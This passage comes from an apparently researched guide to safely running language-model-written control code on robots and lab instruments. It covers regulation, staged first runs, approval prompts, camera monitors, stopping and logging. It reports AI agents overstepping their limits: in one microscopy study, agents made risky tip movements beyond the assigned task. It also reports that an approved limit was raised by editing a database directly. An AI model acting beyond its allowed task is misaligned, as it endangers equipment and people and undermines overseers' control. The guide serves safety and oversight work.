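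The 0.5% doesn't show which case applies. Frequent use can also wear out a mechanical switch. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a guideline on safety-related control systems, points out that most calculations in the standards use a formula suited to electronics and that mechanical parts usually need a different one.

Under the IEC guideline, a demand is an event in which harm would occur if the safety function did nothing, so there can be fewer demands than trips. For example, an arm that exceeds its speed limit in a locked, empty cell may trip the interlock without putting anyone in danger. The operator should still log every trip and look for its cause, because a correct program shouldn't trip an interlock in normal work.

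The low-demand figures can't be used for many machines. Intertek notes that machinery safety standards such as ISO 13849 can require the high-demand or continuous measure. Low demand is more typical of oil, gas and other process plants.

None of these figures apply to the check at the start of this section. In the IEC guideline, "failure" doesn't apply to something made up only of software, because a program doesn't wear out and either contains a mistake or doesn't. A designer therefore can't count a generated check as a layer that fails on, say, 1% of demands.

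### What standards and law require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, counts software as a safety component if it is meant to fulfil a safety function, comes onto the market separately, and could endanger people if it fails. The IEC guideline defines application software as the part that the designer of a safety system adds for a particular machine. Neither definition depends on whether a person or a model wrote the code, so generated code in a safety function is in the same position as any other code.

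The regulation requires a third-party assessment for six categories of product, according to a European Parliament summary. These include safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and machinery with such systems built in. The two categories could cover a camera system that detects people and keeps learning, but apparently not a PLC program that a model wrote once and that doesn't change afterwards.

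The Machinery Regulation will replace the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how the Machinery Regulation relates to the EU's AI Act. EUROGIP explains that a further legal act, due by 2 August 2028, will add the requirements for high-risk AI in machines to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements cover AI that performs a safety function in the machine, such as detecting a person, not AI that helped write the code.

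Three provisions matter to someone who runs generated code on their own equipment:

- The regulation doesn't cover machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. An experimental rig may fall under this exception, but a standard industrial robot doesn't become exempt just because it stands in a laboratory.
- A company that builds a machine for its own use counts as its manufacturer.
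- A digital change can be a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary. A new program that makes a robot cell dangerous enough to need another guard could qualify if the guard requires changes to the safety control system.

Industrial robots also have their own standard, ISO 10218, which was updated in 2025. The simplest arrangement under any of these rules is to use generated code only for the ordinary control program and leave the safety functions to reviewed or certified components. Anyone who wants generated code in a safety function should agree with the assessor in advance on what evidence IEC 61508 and, for a robot, ISO 10218 will require.

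## The first real run, with supervision, monitoring and stopping

The plate script can pass every earlier check and still ruin a sample, for example if the plate sits crooked on the heating block and the liquid stays too cool. Someone has to measure the liquid's temperature, preferably before the wells contain anything valuable.

A first run should therefore go in steps. The operator decides beforehand which conditions will end the run at each step, because it is tempting to let a nearly finished run continue.

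| Step | What the operator does | What ends the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test the stop | Presses it while the machine moves slowly, empty and in free space | The machine stops too late, not at all, or restarts by itself |
| 2. Clear the area | Sends everyone out of reach and removes loose objects | Anyone comes within reach |
| 3. Reduce speed and energy | Lowers the speed, air pressure or motor current at the machine, not in the program | A movement in an unexpected direction or order |
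| 4. Load cheap material | Uses scrap metal, a dummy part or a test liquid | A drop, spill, jam or wrong position |
| 5. Run one cycle | Watches with a hand on the stop and no other task | Anything the operator can't explain |
| 6. Measure the result | Compares it with values written down before the run | A value outside its tolerance |
| 7. Widen | Changes one thing at a time: speed, then material, then number of cycles | Any new deviation, followed by a return to the last step that passed |

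The stop test comes first because the later steps rely on it. If an operator takes one second to react and press the stop button, an arm moving at 250 mm per second travels 250 mm in that time, and an arm moving at a tenth of that speed travels 25 mm. If the nearest clamp is 100 mm away, the operator can prevent a collision only at the lower speed.

Guidance on industrial robots from DGUV, the association of German accident insurers, describes another protection, the enabling device. This switch permits movement only while someone holds it in a specific position, so letting go stops the arm. Pressing the switch must not be enough to start a movement.

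Clearing the area means that everyone leaves, including the person who wrote the prompt, and a few good cycles don't make it safe to go back in. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes an accident in the United States in 2018. A worker adjusted a sensor, asked for a restart and watched three robots complete two cycles without trouble, then stepped into one robot's area during the third cycle and was struck and killed by its arm. A door switch also can't detect a person who is already inside. In 2019, another worker entered a machine to troubleshoot a laser, closed the interlocked door and was struck by a robotic arm, according to *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*.

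For the plate script, the operator can fill the wells with water and measure them with a separate thermometer. The list of expected values might look like this:

| Measurement | Expected | End the run if |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the block to go from 23 to 60 °C | About 4 minutes | It takes more than 6 minutes |
| Water in a middle and a corner well, 10 minutes later | 58 to 60 °C | Either is outside this range |
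| Block temperature after the program ends | Falling | It stays at 60 °C |

One good cycle is weak evidence that the code is reliable. As with random runs in simulation, even 20 in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. The count starts again after a change of material or speed, because later cycles may differ from the tested ones.

### What a person can approve

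Software can also hold each action until a person accepts it. InstrMCP, the system that Cai and colleagues built to connect coding agents to laboratory instruments, has three modes:

| Mode | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| Safe | Read instruments, data and the notebook |
| Unsafe | Also edit and run code, if the experimenter approves each request |
| Dangerous | The same, with automatic approval |

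In the middle mode, the experimenter approves blocks of code rather than each change to an instrument. One block in the paper's example sweeps a magnet from −9 to 9 tesla in 200 steps. All 1,850 benchmark runs used the dangerous mode on virtual instruments, so they provide no evidence about how well people judge approval requests. Cai and colleagues exclude high-risk operations, such as changing the temperature of a cryostat, because these would need interlocks as well as approval.

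The evidence on approval comes mostly from ordinary software. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents that work with files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

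People may take more care with a machine that can hurt them, but frequent prompts and long programs are just as hard to review there. One remedy is to approve a whole plan instead of every step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this among the ways to reduce fatigue, and notes that most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on one line. For the plate script, such a prompt would be:

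```
Run python3 plate_run.py?
```

A technician can judge this one much better:

```
Move the plate from slot D1 to the heater.
Hold it at 60 °C for 30 minutes.
Not in your request: the 30 minutes.
Heating the sample cannot be undone.
```

The last line follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* that prompts should show whether an action is reversible. Ordinary software should generate the description from the dry-run trace, because a model that misread the request could also describe its program wrongly.

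### Approving limits once

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, November 2026), an agent chose which samples to send to an instrument that separates a liquid's components and identifies them by mass. A researcher approved limits for a whole series of measurements, covering the method, injection volume, permitted wells and maximum number of injections, and switched the agent on as a separate step. During one stretch of almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

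The software refused or deferred 12 of the 465 tool calls. Three were repeats of an identical call, three were for wells already in the queue, and one came before the researcher switched the agent on. The agent never exceeded its injection limit or used an unapproved method.

About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher asked for every well to be measured, which required raising the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved limit, so the change was made directly in the database. An installation needs a proper way to change approved limits, or people will bypass the approval step.

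Liu and colleagues also never used the emergency stop or the separate Stop control during the physical run. The emergency stop blocks new requests until a person releases it, but it is unclear what happens to measurements already waiting. The instrument's queue holds 20 runs of seven minutes each, so a full queue takes more than two hours. An operator should press the emergency stop with several harmless runs in the queue to see which still start.

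### Agents that do more than the task

An atomic force microscope scans a surface with a fine tip on a tiny flexible beam, the cantilever. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (2025), Mandal, Soni and colleagues had agents write and run Python on such a microscope, testing each of 100 tasks three times. GPT-4o departed from its instructions in 5.7% of the 300 trials. In one case, the agent was asked only to change the cantilever but also made potentially risky tip movements. The researchers call this "sleepwalking".

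An earlier version of the study, *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025), gives the figure as 15%. The published number is more credible because it fits the 29% total error rate reported in both versions. Both figures come from 2024 models, so they don't show how often current models do this.

As a safeguard, Mandal and colleagues withheld the documentation for critical operations such as laser alignment. But they classed tip control as a general operation, so this restriction wouldn't have prevented the risky movements. They left out human review because it would slow the system down. A list of permitted commands for each task suits a first run better. Changing a cantilever requires only a few commands, and software can end the run at the first command that isn't on the list.

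### A camera that watches the pipette

Besides its rule checker, *AEGIS* has a monitor that watches an Opentrons OT-2 robot through a webcam. For each well, it compares four new images of the pipette tip with images from normal wells. If the new images look unusual, Claude Opus 4.7 examines them and decides whether to pause the robot. The model examines images from about 16% of wells in the default setting. In the thorough setting, it examines images from every well after the first six, which raises the estimated cost of a 96-well plate from $1.63 to $10.33.

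The developers planted one fault in each run and repeated each test five times.

| Fault and liquid | Caught by default | Caught in the thorough setting |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tip, red dye | 5 of 5 | – |
| Incomplete dispense, red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Incomplete dispense, yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Incomplete dispense, water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No liquid drawn up, red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

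Even detecting 5 of 5 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 57%. More checking also made one result slightly worse, probably because a tip that never held liquid looks the same after dispensing as one that emptied normally. Water is a problem in both settings because a clear liquid in a clear tip is almost invisible from the side.

The default setting is weak on a first run because it uses the first six wells to set that day's baseline. One bad well among them does little harm, but if the program makes the same mistake in all six, the monitor may treat the mistake as normal, so someone has to inspect those wells by eye.

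The monitor is also slow. It waits 4 seconds for the images and 5.5 seconds for the model's answer, and then the robot finishes its current operation. In nine paused runs, the robot halted 13.3 seconds after the fault on average. If the program reuses a tip, the next well may already be contaminated by then. An arm moving at 250 mm per second would travel:

0.25 m/s × 13.3 s = 3.3 m

A monitor like this can protect results but not people. To stop the same arm within 100 mm, the system would have to detect the problem and trigger the stop in less than 0.4 seconds, even if the arm then halted instantly. A safety-rated sensor and a hard-wired stop should handle this.

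### Conditions that the software doesn't represent

A camera adds information, but the software still cannot measure some faults. A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp metal tip extremely close to a surface and measures a tiny current. An operator has to condition the tip with voltage pulses or controlled contact before the microscope can take good images. Nobody can see the end of the tip during this work, and the outcome is uncertain. In one run, a pulse made the image worse, and then an identical pulse made it better.

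Cheng, Xu and colleagues gave this job to language-model agents after some training by a human expert (*Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, 2026). The agents chose one command at a time and received new readings after each change. The table shows how they handled different conditions.

| Condition | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately damaged tip | Changed its plan twice after unexpected images | Success in 71 minutes without help |
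| Jammed motor, described in the prompt | Moved 200 to 500 steps at a time and checked each move | Success in 116 minutes without help |
| Same jam and prompt, weaker model | Commanded moves of up to 3,000 steps | Failure |
| Jammed motor, not mentioned | Guessed that the tip had left the crystal and commanded longer moves | Success after the operator explained the jam and raised the motor's voltage |
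| Bent tip, not mentioned | Noticed odd current spikes, suspected a second point on the tip, and finally stopped | Failure, also for the human who took over |
| No clean surface within reach | Stopped and suggested replacing the tip | Success 29 minutes after the operator turned the sample holder by hand |

When nobody had told the agents about a problem, they usually noticed that something was wrong but didn't find the cause. In the bent-tip case, the readings may not have been enough for anyone to find the cause. An ordinary microscope shows the bend, so someone should inspect the tip under one before loading it.

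The jammed motor is the most useful case for other equipment. After the operator had explained the jam, the agent commanded three moves of 2,000 steps each, and the tip moved only about 6.5 nanometres in total. A program that tracks position by adding up its own commands would get the tip's position entirely wrong. The first small movement in any run should therefore be measured independently, and the run should end if the measurement clearly doesn't match the command. Sending a larger command is dangerous because the motor may come free partway through the move.

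### When stopping is dangerous

Cutting all power can itself create a hazard. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends deciding in advance how a robot should exit each action, then testing this by withdrawing its permission to act at random points. A test that stops the machine only between steps misses the difficult cases, in which the robot is interrupted mid-action.

| State when the stop comes | Danger if everything switches off | Safer way to stop |
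|---|---|---|
| Arm holding a glass flask | The gripper opens or the arm sinks | Brake the arm and keep the gripper closed |
| Reagent flowing into a cooled, stirred reactor | Unmixed reagent collects and reacts all at once later | Stop the reagent, but keep stirring and cooling |
| Tool cutting metal | The tool jams and breaks | Stop the feed, back the tool out, then stop the spindle |

If a person is in danger, the operator should press the emergency stop regardless of what happens to the flask. The designer of the stop circuit therefore has to decide beforehand which devices stay powered.

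Recovery brings risks too. The University of York describes experiments in the RECOLL project in which the most dangerous errors seemed to be those that required resetting the whole robot cell. The robot could be left holding a load where people might be standing.

According to Universal Robots' *Preventive Measures*, a robot stop must never reset automatically, and a user has to resume deliberately. An agent that keeps resuming the program would skip the steps that should come first. After a collision, the user removes the obstacle and checks that everyone is out of the way. If there was no collision, the robot is running too close to its limits and the program needs adjusting, for example with lower acceleration.

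Before a restart, the operator should find out why the run stopped, visually check what the machine is holding and where it is, and decide whether the material is still usable. An edited program starts again at step 1 after the earlier checks.

### What to log

The log should record what the machine did as well as what the program requested. Cheng and colleagues' software stores each command with its values and the readings that followed. It also keeps failed readings and refused commands. For a gripper, a useful log might contain:

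| Time | Event | Requested | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:14 | Lower the arm | 20 mm | 20 mm |
| 10:02:19 | Close the gripper | Part held | No part |
| 10:02:20 | Raise the arm | 50 mm | 12 mm |
| 10:02:21 | Operator presses stop | Standstill | After another 4 mm |

This log shows that the program raised the arm without a part, which a list of commands alone would hide. Each run also needs a record of:

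- the program's hash and the versions of its libraries and firmware
- the model that wrote it, the prompt, and any later edits by people
- who approved the run, and what the approval prompt showed
- the material, the starting state and the speed setting
- every stop, manual intervention and changed limit, with the reason.

### Damage and injuries on record

A news search in late 2026, which wasn't exhaustive, found no documented injury or equipment damage traced to control code written by a language model. The closest case is the near miss in Project Fetch, where the organiser caught the robot dog in time.

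This makes a widely reported disaster unlikely, but it is weak evidence about smaller accidents. A laboratory that breaks a pipette or loses a plate has no reason to publish that. Accident records also often omit who or what wrote the program. The summaries of the 2018 and 2019 robot accidents leave it out, though both happened before language models were writing such programs.

Investigators may not be able to reconstruct the cause either. Yoav Levy, whose company sells monitoring for connected machines, says in *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?* (Hinton, 2026) that a robot can cause the same damage whether it was hacked, has faulty software or has the wrong settings. Even if investigators find faulty software, they can't tell whether a model wrote it unless someone kept a record.

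The number of runs is also unknown, so no one can calculate an accident rate. Even zero injuries in 1,000 comparable runs would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 3 in 1,000. Most published experiments had trained people standing by, so their record is a poor guide to unsupervised runs.
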